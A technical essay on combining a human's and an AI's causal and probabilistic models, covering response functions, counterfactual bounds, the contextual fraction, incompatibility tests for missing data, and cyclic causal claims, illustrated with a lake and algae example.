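A safer policy would let the AI override the human about causes, but not about variables that express what the human wants. For those, we could insist on the stricter conditions, under which the AI may add detail but must preserve the human's conclusions. We would have to decide in advance which variables express what the human wants. We would also need to know what an AI has considered. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest asking the experts or looking at their published experiments, but neither is obviously reliable for a trained network.

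### Checking the conditions, and newer methods

Both tests can be hard to carry out. If each equation is a full table of inputs and outputs, a computer can check Alrajeh and colleagues' conditions in time that grows moderately with the size of the tables. But a table for 20 binary causes has about a million rows.

When the equations are written as compact formulas, the check is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for every input, and no known method for that problem is always fast. Suppose C equals some formula in one model and always equals 1 in the other. The models then agree about C exactly when the formula is true for every input.

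Friedenberg and Halpern's test is probably harder still. It requires checking, for every intervention the other expert considered, whether some setting of the inputs reproduces the result. Computer scientists believe this class of "for every, there exists" problems is more difficult. Friedenberg and Halpern still expect the test to be feasible for models in the physical and social sciences, which often have few variables. That is less reassuring for an AI's world model, which may have far more.

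Recent work has mostly tried instead to find the single most accurate graph. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) proposes drawing on many experts at once. It argues that combining whole graphs works poorly when individuals contradict each other, and that asking about particular links makes better use of fragmented knowledge. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) starts with graphs that several algorithms have learned from data, and uses a fallible expert to judge whether an arrow exists and which way it points. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) notes that keeping the most frequent arrows doesn't guarantee an acyclic graph here either.

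Schooltink and Zennaro's causal embeddings are closer to the question of a joint model. They can also handle shared variables that differ in their level of detail, which Alrajeh and colleagues exclude.

Experts can also try to settle their differences before anyone merges their models. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), automated experts that specialise in different relations between events, such as their order in time, debate the causal links they disagree about. All of them were more accurate after the debate, although one made many incorrect changes. A similar debate between a human and an AI could resolve a conflict that no merging rule can. But the joint model would refine the views they hold after the debate, so the human would need to check that the AI had persuaded them with good reasons.

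## Models that conflict only in their counterfactuals

The famine experts expected different results from the same experiment. Two causal models can also have no joint model even when each agrees with every experiment on its own variables, because they disagree about what would have happened in individual cases. Gresele and colleagues constructed such a pair for the *structural causal marginal problem*, the version of their causal marginal problem in which every model is an SCM.

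Their abstract example can be applied to the lake. Let Z be 1 in weeks when algae bloom, which is half of all weeks. The AI's model has a single cause of blooms, X, which is 1 when the aerators run. In trials, the bloom rate is 50% whether the aerators are on or off. The human's model also has a single cause, Y, which is 1 when there is phosphate in the water. Phosphate is present in 60% of weeks, and algae never bloom without it. The two causes are independent, and nobody has recorded both in the same weeks.

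### Response functions

A binary cause can determine a binary effect in only four ways, called *response functions*:

| Response function | Aerators off | Aerators on | Weight in the AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No bloom | No bloom | λ |
| Always | Bloom | Bloom | λ |
| Copy | No bloom | Bloom | 0.5 − λ |
| Reverse | Bloom | No bloom | 0.5 − λ |

An SCM can have any number of random inputs, but each setting of them reduces the equation for Z to one of these four functions. Counterfactuals depend only on each function's probability, which we can call its weight. In the first lake example, the doomed, robust and sensitive fish stocks followed the functions "never", "always" and "copy".

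The trials give two equations. The weights of "never" and "copy" must add up to the probability of no bloom with the aerators off, and the weights of "never" and "reverse" must add up to the probability of no bloom with them on. All four weights must also add up to 1. Three equations for four unknowns leave one free number, λ, which here can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

If λ is 0.5, the aerators never affect whether a bloom occurs. If λ is 0, running them causes a bloom in half of all weeks and prevents one in the other half. Trials of the aerators can't distinguish these cases. Gresele and colleagues call the combined weight of "copy" and "reverse" the *counterfactual influence* of the cause, which here is 1 − 2λ.

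Suppose the AI's model has λ = 0, so that switching the aerators always switches the outcome. The human's model has no free parameter like λ. Since blooms never occur without phosphate, "always" and "reverse" have no weight. For blooms to occur in half of all weeks, "copy" must have weight 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for "never".

### Sixteen unknowns

A joint model has two binary causes, so there are four combinations of their values and 2⁴ = 16 response functions. Holding one cause fixed turns each of these into one of the original four response functions. For example, one joint function gives a bloom only when there is phosphate and the aerators are on. It acts as "copy" for the aerators in weeks with phosphate and as "never" in other weeks. In the AI's model, it therefore contributes 60% of its weight to "copy" and 40% to "never".

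In general, the weight of function j in the AI's model must equal

Σ P(Y = y) · (total weight of the joint functions that become j when Y = y), summed over y.

The same rule, with X held fixed, gives the weights in the human's model. A joint SCM is *counterfactually consistent* with both models when its 16 weights satisfy all eight of these linear equations. The weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Linear programming can find such weights or show that none exist.

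In the lake example, only the four joint functions that never give a bloom without phosphate can have positive weight. The equations then determine their weights for each value of λ:

| When a bloom occurs | Weight | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | (λ − 0.4)/0.6 | −2/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Whenever there is phosphate | λ/0.6 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| With phosphate and aerators on | (0.5 − λ)/0.6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
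| With phosphate and aerators off | (0.5 − λ)/0.6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

A weight can't be negative, so λ must be at least 0.4. The AI's model with λ = 0 therefore has no joint model with the human's.

We can also see this without the table. In 40% of weeks there is no phosphate, so no bloom occurs whether or not the aerators run, and "never" must have a weight of at least 0.4. Given the trial results, "always" must have the same weight as "never", which leaves at most 0.2 for "copy" and "reverse" together. The aerators can therefore matter in at most 20% of weeks. If phosphate were present in only 50% of weeks, they could not matter at all.

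The conflict doesn't show up in probabilities or experiments. The two tables share only Z and give it the same distribution, so some joint distribution matches both. A model in which only phosphate affects blooms also reproduces the results of every trial.

In this example the data fully determine the human's model, so the AI's model is the one that has to be revised. More often each model has a parameter that the data leave free, and the equations rule out certain pairs of values, so a conflict does not show which model is wrong.

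### A medicine that might do harm

Gresele and colleagues also apply the method to a medicine for a disease whose symptoms sometimes last more than ten days. Symptoms last that long in 50% of untreated patients and 40% of treated patients, so the medicine helps on average. But the same figures could also arise if the medicine sped up recovery for 50% of patients, delayed it for 40%, and made no difference to the remaining 10%.

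Suppose that another study, which doesn't record who took the medicine, finds that 40% of people have a certain genotype and that all of them have long symptoms. These people have long symptoms with or without the medicine. Since only 40% of treated patients have long symptoms, everybody else must recover quickly when treated. The medicine therefore harms nobody. It helps only 10% of patients, because 60% recover quickly with it and 50% recover quickly without it.

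Sani, Mastakouri and Janzing (2023), in *Bounding probabilities of causation through the causal marginal problem*, give a general formula for cases like this, where some value of the second cause settles the outcome. The weight of "copy" is at most the smaller of

P(Z = 0 | X = 0) − s₀ and P(Z = 1 | X = 1) − s₁,

where s₀ is the share of the population for whom Y guarantees Z = 0, and s₁ the share for whom it guarantees Z = 1. If Z = 1 means a quick recovery, the medicine can help at most 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 of patients. The trial alone shows that it helps at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the two limits coincide.

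Few real causes guarantee an outcome, but the bounds loosen only gradually as exceptions become more common. Suppose blooms occurred in 5% of weeks without phosphate, and the aerators ran half the time. At most 10% of weeks without phosphate could then have a bloom under at least one aerator setting. "Never" would still need a weight of at least 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36, so the aerators could matter in at most 28% of weeks.

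### How much a second model rules out

To see how often a second model helps, Gresele and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases in each of two settings. For each case they drew the probabilities of X and Y, and the probability of Z for each combination of their values, then computed one table for X and Z and another for Y and Z. They compared the pairs of SCMs in which each SCM fits its own table with the pairs that also fit a joint model.

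In both settings, the set of admissible models shrank in at least 30% of cases. The reduction was often small or zero, but sometimes more than half. Reductions were larger in the setting where the probabilities of Z tended to be close to 0 or 1. Every case started from a joint distribution, so the simulations measure how much a second model narrows the choice, not how often two independently built SCMs would be incompatible.

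Gresele and colleagues also prove that if any joint model exists, there is one in which both causes have the weakest counterfactual influence that their tables allow, so the models with the weakest influence are never ruled out.

We can assume that each cause, on average, makes Z more likely or leaves it unchanged, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 covers the other possibilities. We can then choose probabilities of Z for the four combinations of X and Y that fit both tables and never decrease when either cause is switched on. For each case, we draw a random threshold and let Z occur if its probability is above the threshold. Switching on a cause may bring about Z but never prevents it, so "reverse" has no weight and the influence is as weak as it can be.

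A second study of this kind can therefore show that a medicine harms nobody, but showing that it harms somebody requires a study that records both causes. For example, if the medicine made long symptoms more common among people with a particular gene, it would have to harm some of them.

Sani and colleagues explain in terms of information why models with a strong influence are easier to refute. Suppose the aerators run half the time and λ = 0. Then knowing everything else that affects blooms would not help you predict one unless you also knew whether the aerators were running. But phosphate is one of those other factors, and it does help on its own. It provides 0.61 of the 1 bit needed to know whether a bloom occurs, which leaves at most 0.39 for the influence of the aerators. This limit is looser than the exact one of 0.2, but the method also works when variables have many values and doesn't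 require a list of response functions.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that we know the causal graph, and a small change to the graph can reverse the conclusion. Suppose phosphate is present in half of all weeks and a bloom occurs in exactly those weeks. If the aerators don't affect phosphate, they never affect whether a bloom occurs. But suppose they stir up the sediment, whose state changes at random from week to week. In half of all weeks they release phosphate that would have stayed on the bottom, and in the other half they bury phosphate that would have stayed in the water.

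In every week, the aerators now determine whether there is a bloom. Yet phosphate is still present half the time whether they run or not, and every experiment on the aerators, the phosphate or both has the same result as before. We can exclude this possibility only if we already know that the aerators do not change the phosphate in any individual week. In the medical example the corresponding assumption is safe, because taking a medicine doesn't change the genotype a patient was born with.

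The calculation also assumes no hidden common causes. If the operators ran the aerators only in weeks with phosphate, the human's records would include no phosphate-free week with the aerators on, so no one could tell from them whether the aerators would cause a bloom in such a week. Recording X and Y together, even without Z, would expose this problem.

Gresele and colleagues show that the equations remain linear when there are hidden common causes, but have many more unknowns. Each separate model has four free numbers, or two if experimental results are available, and the joint model has 64 weights. With hidden common causes, experiments on one variable at a time may not be enough to predict even the result of setting both. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives two SCMs that match on all observations and all single-variable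 experiments. If the first cause is set to 0 and the second to 1, the effect never occurs in one model but occurs a quarter of the time in the other, assuming the random inputs are fair coins.

Finally, the method needs variables with finitely many values and, in practice, few causes. Three binary causes have 256 joint response functions, and five have more than four billion. Continuous variables have no finite list of response functions, but one can group their values into ranges or allow only sufficiently simple functions, which also reduces the number of possible joint models. *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) simplifies a related problem by dropping some of the constraints. This can widen the bounds but can't make them wrong, because every model that meets all the constraints also meets the remaining ones. The multi-resolution version of Schooltink and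 Zennaro drops the assumption that both models describe Z at the same level of detail.

### Do counterfactuals have empirical content?

In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactuals "metaphysical". He argued that either no observation could refute them or people could reach the same conclusions without them. For example, nobody can observe the same week both with and without the aerators.

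Gresele and colleagues reply that adding a variable can refute a counterfactual model even when no experiment on the original variables could. The random input in the AI's equation stands for everything else that affects blooms, and measuring phosphate reveals part of it. They also draw on Karl Popper's view that a hypothesis gains support by surviving tests it could have failed. Adding variables can support a model with strong counterfactual influence in this way, but not one with the weakest possible influence, which would have passed in any case.

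This reply only partly answers Dawid. The phosphate data rule out λ = 0 because they imply that running the aerators can't cause a bloom when there is no phosphate. An experiment that sets both variables could test this, so Dawid could accept the conclusion without accepting counterfactuals. The argument also relies on the aerators never changing the phosphate in any individual week, which is a counterfactual claim. No data on X, Y and Z alone could narrow the remaining range of 0.4 to 0.5 for λ.

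De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, treats untestable counterfactual assumptions as choices. In one example, a trial establishes how health scores are distributed at each dose of a drug. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5, below that dose's average of 7.8. Two assumptions fit the trial perfectly but imply different scores for her at a dose of 6. She would have scored 6.9 if patients keep their rank at every dose, and 12.6 if the ranks are reversed between the two doses.

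De Lara therefore separates what experiments can test from what the analyst has to choose, but still considers counterfactuals necessary because people use them to define harm and individual fairness. This is compatible with Gresele and colleagues' result, because measuring another set of variables may rule out a choice that was free for the first set.

*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves a conjecture by Shu and colleagues about how tightly experimental and observational data can bound probabilities of causation, for variables with any finite number of values. These bounds are exact, so narrowing them further requires extra assumptions or extra variables.

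*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise between the views of Dawid and Judea Pearl, the leading defender of counterfactuals. Pearl's approach assumes that each week has a definite response function, even if nobody knows which. Beckers shows that such a function may correspond to nothing real, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a cause has several states that can't be subdivided, and a coarse variable records only whether the cause is in one particular state. Making the coarse model deterministic would require a second variable to distinguish the other states. The second variable would have to be able to vary whatever the coarse variable's value, so it would also subdivide the state that the coarse variable singles out, which is impossible.

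Beckers's alternative applies to models that include every real cause and treat any remaining variation as chance. The outcomes under different interventions are then independent random draws. If phosphate and the aerators are the only causes, then in a week with phosphate, a bloom has probability 5/6 with the aerators on and, independently, 5/6 with them off. These outcomes differ with probability 2 · 5/6 · 1/6 = 5/18, so the aerators matter in 0.6 · 5/18, or one-sixth, of all weeks. When the bounds are too wide to support a decision, Sani and colleagues suggest choosing the maximum-entropy joint model, which also gives one-sixth here.

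The same approach gives a different answer when applied to the AI's model alone. If the aerators were the only cause, the outcomes with them on and off would be two independent fair coin flips, so the aerators would change the outcome in half of all weeks. The phosphate data limit this to 20%, so the AI's model must be missing a cause, and anyone relying on its counterfactuals has to add phosphate first.

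## Detecting that no joint distribution exists

In the algae example, linear programming showed that no set of weights fitted both causal models. The same technique decides whether ordinary tables have a joint distribution. The lake's four tables have already failed a test designed for loops of four binary variables. Linear programming works for any overlap pattern, as long as the variables have finitely many values, and it provides a proof when no joint distribution exists.

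### An unknown for every joint state

H1, H2, A1 and A2 have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values. The probability of each combination is an unknown, and each table entry gives an equation in these unknowns. For example, the AI's table gives A1 = 1 and A2 = 0 together a probability of 0.15, so the four unknowns with those values must add up to 0.15. The four tables have four entries each, which makes 16 equations, nine of them independent. Any solution without negative numbers is a joint distribution, and if there is no such solution, the tables are incompatible.

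Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, write the equations as

M · d = v, with d ≥ 0.

Here v lists the table entries, d lists the unknowns, and M is a grid of 0s and 1s that records which unknowns contribute to which entry. Each column of M contains the tables we would get if one combination occurred every day. Each joint distribution corresponds to a weighted average of the 16 columns, so the compatible tables are exactly these weighted averages. The compatible tables form a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

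If v lies outside the polytope, a flat surface separates the two. The surface gives a vector y, with one coefficient for each table entry, such that y · v is negative but the product of y with every column of M is zero or more. If a joint distribution existed, v would be a weighted average of the columns and y · v could not be negative, so y is a certificate of incompatibility. Farkas proved in 1902 that such a y always exists when the equations have no non-negative solution.

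### Reading the certificate as bets

A table entry of 0.15 can serve as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if that combination occurs. The coefficients in y then define a package of bets. The package doesn't lose money in any of the 16 states, yet its price under the tables is negative, so the bettor is paid to take it.

For the lake, the bettor sells a ticket that pays 1 if A1 and A2 differ. Its price in the AI's table is 0.30. The bettor also buys a ticket for each of the other three pairs, at 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, which leaves the bettor with 0.05 before anyone looks at the lake.

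The value changes an even number of times around the loop, so only a few outcomes are possible. If all the values are equal, no ticket pays. If A1 and A2 differ and so does one other pair, the bettor pays 1 and receives 1. In every other state, the bettor receives 2 more than they pay. The total gain is therefore 0.05 in half of the states and 2.05 in the other half.

The other parties to these bets can all be rational. The human trades only on H1 and H2, the AI only on A1 and A2, and whoever compiled the translation tables trades on the other two pairs. Each considers the price fair, and only someone who accepts all four tables is committed to the whole loss. The bettor could improve each of the four prices by 0.01 for the other side and still be sure of a 0.01 profit.

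Settling the bets requires checking all four pairs on the same day. This is possible at the lake but not in a Bell experiment, so the laboratories can publish four accurate tables without anyone being able to collect on the bets.

Some certificates are simpler still. Suppose a human, an AI and a lake inspector each report the distribution of one variable, and strict rules determine which values can occur together. The human assigns probability 0.4 to "healthy", the AI to cluster a3, and the inspector to "closed to bathing". If no two of these can happen on the same day, no joint distribution fits all three reports, because the probabilities add up to 1.20. Someone who sold a ticket on each at these prices, with each ticket paying 1 if its event happens, would collect 1.20 and never pay out more than 1. Any two of the reports would pass this test, since their probabilities add up to only 0.80.

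*Testing Exclusion and Shape Restrictions in Potential Outcomes Models* (2025) gives conditions under which checks of this kind are enough. Whenever every two values in a set can occur together, the whole set must be able to occur together. The graph of permitted pairs must also be *perfect*, a technical condition that excludes, for example, a ring of five values. With two models the graph is always perfect, which is why comparing pairs of events was enough for the ecologist's translation rules.

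### The contextual fraction

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a slight conflict from a total one. Abramsky and colleagues therefore look for the largest share of the tables that a joint distribution can account for. They replace the equations with inequalities and maximise the total weight:

maximise the sum of b, subject to M · b ≤ v and b ≥ 0.

The share left over is the *contextual fraction*. It runs from 0 for compatible tables to 1 for tables that no joint distribution explains even in part. For the lake, the best solution is:

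| State of the four variables | Weight |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 0.70 |
| Only A1 differs from the rest | 0.10 |
| Only A2 differs from the rest | 0.10 |
| H1 and A1 agree, H2 and A2 agree, but H1 and H2 differ | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.95 |

Across the states in the table, H1 and H2 differ with weight 0.05 and each translated pair differs with weight 0.10, as the tables require. A1 and A2 differ with weight 0.25, but the tables require 0.30. To add the missing 0.05, we would need a state where A1 and A2 differ while the other three pairs agree, and no such state exists.

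No other solution covers more than 95% of the tables. The four events found earlier with Fremlin's condition have probabilities that add up to only 0.95, although at least one of them happens in every state. A package of tickets on all four therefore costs 0.95 and always pays at least 1. If a joint distribution could account for more than 95% of the tables, the package would have to cost more than 0.95. So the contextual fraction is exactly 5%. By linear programming duality, the lowest price of a package that is sure to pay at least 1 always equals the largest share of the tables that a joint distribution can cover.

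A loop of binary variables can violate only one of its inequalities at a time. *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) points out that the contextual fraction of a loop is therefore the size of the violation divided by the largest possible violation. The Delft experiment measured 2.42 where the limit is 2 and the largest conceivable value is 4, which gives a contextual fraction of about 21%. Quantum theory allows at most 41%, and Specker's three boxes reach 100%.

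The 5% fraction is a share of the tables' probability, so it doesn't identify a set of bad days. It also differs from the size of the smallest correction, which for the lake is only 1.25 percentage points per figure.

Abramsky and colleagues prove that merging values never increases the fraction. If the human merges "strained" and "dying" into "unhealthy", a conflict may disappear, but a new one can't arise. Anyone with large tables can therefore start with simplified versions. If those conflict, so do the originals. The open-source Python package *ConteXtuAlity* (2026) includes the linear program.

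### How the cost grows

With n variables of k values each, the program has kⁿ unknowns. That is 16 for the four lake variables, but 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, for 20 binary variables on each side.

A cleverer method could avoid listing every state, but there is good reason to think that none is always fast, because colouring a map with three colours can be written as a marginal problem. Each country is a variable with the values red, green and blue. For every two neighbouring countries, a table gives probability 1/6 to each of the six ways to colour them differently. These tables are locally consistent, because each country has each colour with probability 1/3 in every table that includes it. If the tables have a joint distribution, any state with positive probability is a proper colouring, meaning that neighbouring countries have different colours. Conversely, randomly permuting the three colours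 in any proper colouring gives a joint distribution with the required tables. The tables are therefore compatible exactly when the map can be properly coloured with three colours, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete. A fast method for all marginal problems would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Logicians met the same difficulty in *probabilistic satisfiability*, which asks whether given probabilities for a set of logical statements can all hold at once. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved this problem NP-complete in 1988. A few years later, Itamar Pitowsky proved the same for membership in what he called the correlation polytope, which covers binary variables with tables for pairs.

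A proof of incompatibility can be harder to check than a proof of compatibility. Tables for all 780 pairs of the 40 binary variables impose 821 independent equations, and if a solution exists, some solution gives positive probability to at most 821 of the trillion states. Anyone could check such a list in seconds. A certificate of incompatibility needs no more coefficients than that, but we also have to check that the bets don't lose in any of the trillion states, which can be as hard as the original problem.

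Acyclic overlap patterns need none of this, because locally consistent tables with such a pattern always have a joint distribution. For patterns that are only partly cyclic, Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, prove several shortcuts for computing an index that equals the contextual fraction when the tables are locally consistent. Dropping variables that appear in only one table leaves the index unchanged. If the variables of one table separate the rest of the pattern into two parts, we can compute the index for each part together with that table. The index for the whole pattern is at least the larger of these two values and at most their sum.

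When the same variable appears in every table, the index is the average of the indices for each of its values. Splitting the tables by that variable can reveal a conflict that averages hide. Suppose people record the oxygen reading in all four lake tables, and readings are normal on half of all days. A1 and A2 differ on 30% of those days and on 10% of the others. The figures for the other three pairs are the same as before on both kinds of day and total 25%. Overall, A1 and A2 differ on 20% of days, which is within the 25% limit. But the index is 0.05 for days with normal readings and 0 for the others, so the index for the whole set is 0.025.

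For small patterns, it also makes sense to work out the complete list of inequalities once and reuse it. Berrett and Samworth did this by computer for four binary variables. Apart from local consistency and the requirement that no entry is negative, they found:

| Tables | Number of inequalities |
|---|---|
| Loop of four pairs | 8 |
| All pairs except one | 8 |
| All six pairs | 32 |
| One triple and the three remaining pairs | 28 |
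| All four triples | 32 |

These lists grow quickly. If two variables have r and s values and a third is binary, testing the three pair tables already takes (2ʳ − 2)(2ˢ − 2) inequalities, which is more than a million for r = s = 10.

### Entropic tests

Fritz and Chaves describe a cheaper test that uses only the entropy of each table. Write Ent(X | Y) for the entropy that X still has, on average, once we know Y. If the lake's variables had a joint distribution, they would satisfy

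Ent(A2 | A1) ≤ Ent(H1 | A1) + Ent(H2 | H1) + Ent(A2 | H2).

We can go from A1 to A2 in steps, through H1 and H2, so the uncertainty about A2 once we know A1 is at most the sum of the uncertainties at each step.

With the lake's figures, the left side is 0.881 bits and the right side is 0.469 + 0.286 + 0.469 = 1.224 bits. The inequality holds, so the test does not detect the conflict. It could not detect any conflict between A1 and A2 here, since a binary variable never has more than 1 bit of entropy.

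The entropic test does better when the other tables are more precise. If the other three pairs each differed on only 1% of days, a joint distribution would allow A1 and A2 to differ on at most 3% of days, and the test would detect a conflict from about 4%. It would stop detecting one above about 96%, because two variables that almost always differ have the same entropies as two that almost always agree. Specker's boxes pass the test for this reason, although their contextual fraction is 100%.

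Entropies are attractive because their number does not depend on how many values each variable has. Five variables with ten values each have 100,000 joint states but only 31 entropies. Independence assumptions are also easy to include in the test, because they are linear equations in the entropies but not in the probabilities. This is useful for causal graphs, which usually imply many independences.

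Fritz and Chaves computed complete lists of the standard entropic inequalities only for up to five variables, and their attempts with six did not finish. They proved a general formula for loops, so a loop of any length is easy to check. The standard inequalities cannot detect incompatible marginals when the variables are continuous.

### Tables estimated from samples

So far the tables have been exact. Suppose instead that people label H1 and H2 on 100 days and H1 and A1 on another 100. The lake might be healthy on 52 days in the first sample and 47 in the second by chance. If we treat these tables as exact, they are not locally consistent, so no joint distribution reproduces them.

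Sampling error affects the rest of the test less. Local consistency is a set of exact equations, which samples almost never satisfy, but the loop conditions are inequalities and usually leave some room. If both translation errors were 13%, A1 and A2 could differ on up to 31% of days, so a figure of 30% would pass by one percentage point. Berrett and Samworth prove that, for every overlap pattern, the compatible tables form a region of full dimension within the set of locally consistent tables.

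Their paper is about missing data. Suppose some people skip questions in a survey. The missing answers are *missing completely at random*, or MCAR, if which questions a person skips has nothing to do with what their answers to all the questions would have been. Each group of people who answered the same questions is then a random sample of the whole population, so the groups' tables must be compatible. The lake fits this description if we treat each day as a record of four variables with two missing.

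Berrett and Samworth show that a test of MCAR can detect only incompatibility. If the tables are compatible, some joint distribution fits them, and deleting values at random from a sample of it gives data with the same distribution as the real data, so no test can tell the two apart. In their example, someone draws numbers from a bell curve around zero and records only those that aren't negative. The data look the same as a random half of a sample from a distribution that has no negative numbers. Similarly, if people never label anything at the lake in bad weather, all four tables could be compatible and still misrepresent the year.

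### The incompatibility index

The index is the smallest ε for which the tables can be split as

tables = (1 − ε) · (compatible tables) + ε · (any tables).

Unlike the contextual fraction, the index doesn't require local consistency, so it also works for samples. It can also be defined in terms of bets. You place one bet on each table, such that no bet can lose more than 1 and the bets together never lose. The index is the largest amount per table that someone who accepts the tables as fair prices would pay you to take the bets. For the lake, the total is 0.20 across four tables, so the index is 0.05.

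The test rejects compatibility when the index of the sampled tables exceeds a threshold. If table S has k_S entries and comes from n_S records, then

threshold = ½ · Σ √((k_S − 1)/n_S) + √(½ · ln(1/α) · Σ 1/n_S)

keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α, for any sample size and any compatible tables. The test will also find any real conflict, given enough data.

The test can require a lot of data. With four tables of four entries, each from n days, and α = 5%, the threshold is about 5.9/√n. A measured index of 0.05 exceeds it only if each table comes from more than about 14,000 days. The guarantee of detecting a true index of 0.05 with 95% probability requires about 56,000 days per table. The rough calculation for the same conflict, with a standard error of 2.5 points at 700 days per figure, implied that far less data would be enough, partly because it assumed that the inequality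 was chosen in advance. The index measures the worst conflict found in the data, and a conflict selected this way is more likely to be due to chance.

Berrett and Samworth therefore suggest a less conservative version for practical use, which gives up the strict guarantee. It finds the compatible tables closest to the data, draws 99 artificial datasets from them, and computes the index of each. These 99 values show how large the index can get by chance alone. The test rejects at the 5% level if at most four of them are at least as large as the index of the real data.

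In their first experiment, three tables each covered a different pair of three variables. Two of the variables were binary, and the third had two, four or six values. Each table had 200 observations, and they repeated every setting 5,000 times. They compared their test with one that Fuchs proposed in 1982, which needs some complete records, so they gave it 200 of these in addition to the tables. Both tests controlled the rate of false alarms. Even without the extra data, the new test was considerably better at finding conflicts, and its advantage grew with the number of values.

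The second experiment had five binary variables and five tables, each omitting one variable. Only the new test kept the false alarm rate at 5%. Fuchs's test exceeded that rate at every number of complete records tried, from 25 to 200. Both experiments used artificial data whose true index was known, so they don't show how often real datasets are incompatible.

### Testing correlations only

A full test of 200 binary variables would have more than 10⁶⁰ unknowns. Bordino and Berrett (2024), in *Tests of Missing Completely At Random based on sample covariance matrices*, make problems of this size manageable by using only means, variances and correlations. The main question is then whether the correlations from the different tables fit into one matrix that gives no weighted sum of the variables a negative variance. *Semidefinite programming*, a relative of linear programming, can check this in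 time polynomial in the number of variables.

Their index has the same form as before but uses sets of correlations instead of tables. To allow for sampling error, they transform the data so that its correlations become compatible, then resample it to see how large an index arises by chance.

The experiments used loops of 100 and 200 variables, with 200 observations for each neighbouring pair. Little's 1988 test, the standard alternative, doesn't work on these loops because it needs every pair of variables to appear together somewhere in the data. On triangles, where both tests work, the new test was the best at finding incompatible correlations. With skewed, heavy-tailed data, the version of Little's test that uses both means and covariances raised too many false alarms.

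The correlation test did worse in simulations where Bordino and Berrett generated complete records and then deleted values in some columns depending on the values in others, as often happens in real surveys. The correlations were only mildly incompatible, and the test rarely detected it. A difference in means between groups with different values missing revealed the problem instead. Bordino and Berrett recommend combining separate tests of means, variances and correlations. In practice, simple local inconsistency may be a more common sign of incompatibility than a conflict that appears only when a loop closes.

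The correlation test would also miss the conflict at the lake no matter how many days people recorded, because numerical variables can have the same four correlations.

*Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025), which develops another test, reports that most existing tests compare some measure across patterns of missing values. Comparing the shared variables this way would reveal no problem in the lake tables, which are locally consistent.

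### Narrowing down the source of a conflict

Neither the index nor the certificate identifies which claim is wrong, but the certificate can narrow the search. If it contains no bet on a table, the other tables conflict even without that one. We can also look for a *minimal conflicting subset*, a set of incompatible tables that would become compatible if we removed any one of them.

A minimal conflicting subset is straightforward to find because, as Bordino and Berrett prove for correlations, adding information never lowers the index. The same is true of tables, since a joint distribution that fits a set of tables also fits every subset of it. We can therefore remove each table in turn, leaving it out if the rest still conflict and putting it back otherwise. After one pass, the remaining tables form a minimal conflicting subset, and at least one of them has to change.

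At the lake, this does not help by itself, because any three of the four tables are compatible, so any of the four could be wrong. More tables can help. Suppose the human adds H3, whether the water is clear, and the AI has a third feature, A3. H1 and H3 differ on 5% of days, H3 and A3 on 10%, and A1 and A3 on 30%. These three tables and the table for H1 and A1 form a second loop, which has the same 5-point conflict as the first.

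There are now seven tables and two minimal conflicting subsets, which share only the table for H1 and A1. Removing that table or raising its error rate from 10% to 15% resolves both conflicts. Any repair that leaves it unchanged has to change at least two other tables. Raymond Reiter worked out this kind of reasoning in 1987 for diagnosing faulty equipment, where the simplest explanation is the smallest set of parts that accounts for every conflict.

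This makes the translation of H1 the most likely source of the error, but only if errors in different tables are independent. They may not be here, because both 30% figures come from the AI's model, and a single mistake in reading A1 out of the AI's network could distort both. Such a mistake would be as simple an explanation as a bad translation.

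## Detecting that no joint causal model exists

Causal claims can conflict around a loop even when they include no numbers. Suppose three reports about the lake each cover two variables. One finds that algae use up oxygen, another that a lack of oxygen kills fish, and a third that dead fish release nutrients that feed algae. Any two of these claims form a chain, but all three form a cycle.

No acyclic model contains all three claims. In an acyclic model, we can list the variables so that causes always come before their effects. Algae would have to come before oxygen, oxygen before fish deaths, and fish deaths before algae. Adding hidden variables doesn't help, because one variable can affect another only along a path of arrows, and joining the three paths still makes a cycle. The probabilities in the three reports could still fit a single joint distribution.

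Such a conflict is easy to find by repeatedly deleting any variable that no arrow points to, along with the arrows that leave it. If every variable is deleted, the order of deletion is a possible causal order. Otherwise, the remaining variables contain a cycle. This cycle proves the conflict, and resolving it requires removing at least one of the cycle's arrows.

### Models with feedback

One reply is that lakes really do have feedback. Let a, b and c measure algae, lack of oxygen and fish deaths, with the equations

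a = 0.5c + u, b = 0.5a + v, c = 0.5b + w,

where u, v and w are outside inputs. If somebody raises a by 1, b rises by 0.5, as the first report claims, and the other two claims hold in the same way.

But raising b by 1 also raises c by 0.5, and therefore a by 0.25. If the first report also found that oxygen has no effect on algae, this model contradicts it. A model with feedback can include all three arrows, but it usually can't also satisfy a claim that each effect runs only one way.

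Equations with feedback may also have no solution. Suppose B copies A, C copies B, and A takes the opposite value to C. Each equation determines its effect if somebody sets its cause, but no values satisfy all three at once.

Adding time often works better. This week's algae affect this week's oxygen, which affects this week's fish deaths, which affect next week's algae. This model is acyclic and keeps all three claims, because this week's algae and next week's algae are separate variables. In the example without a solution, the values would flip on each pass around the loop. The repair fails if the third report found an effect on algae within the same week.

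### Asking language models about pairs of variables

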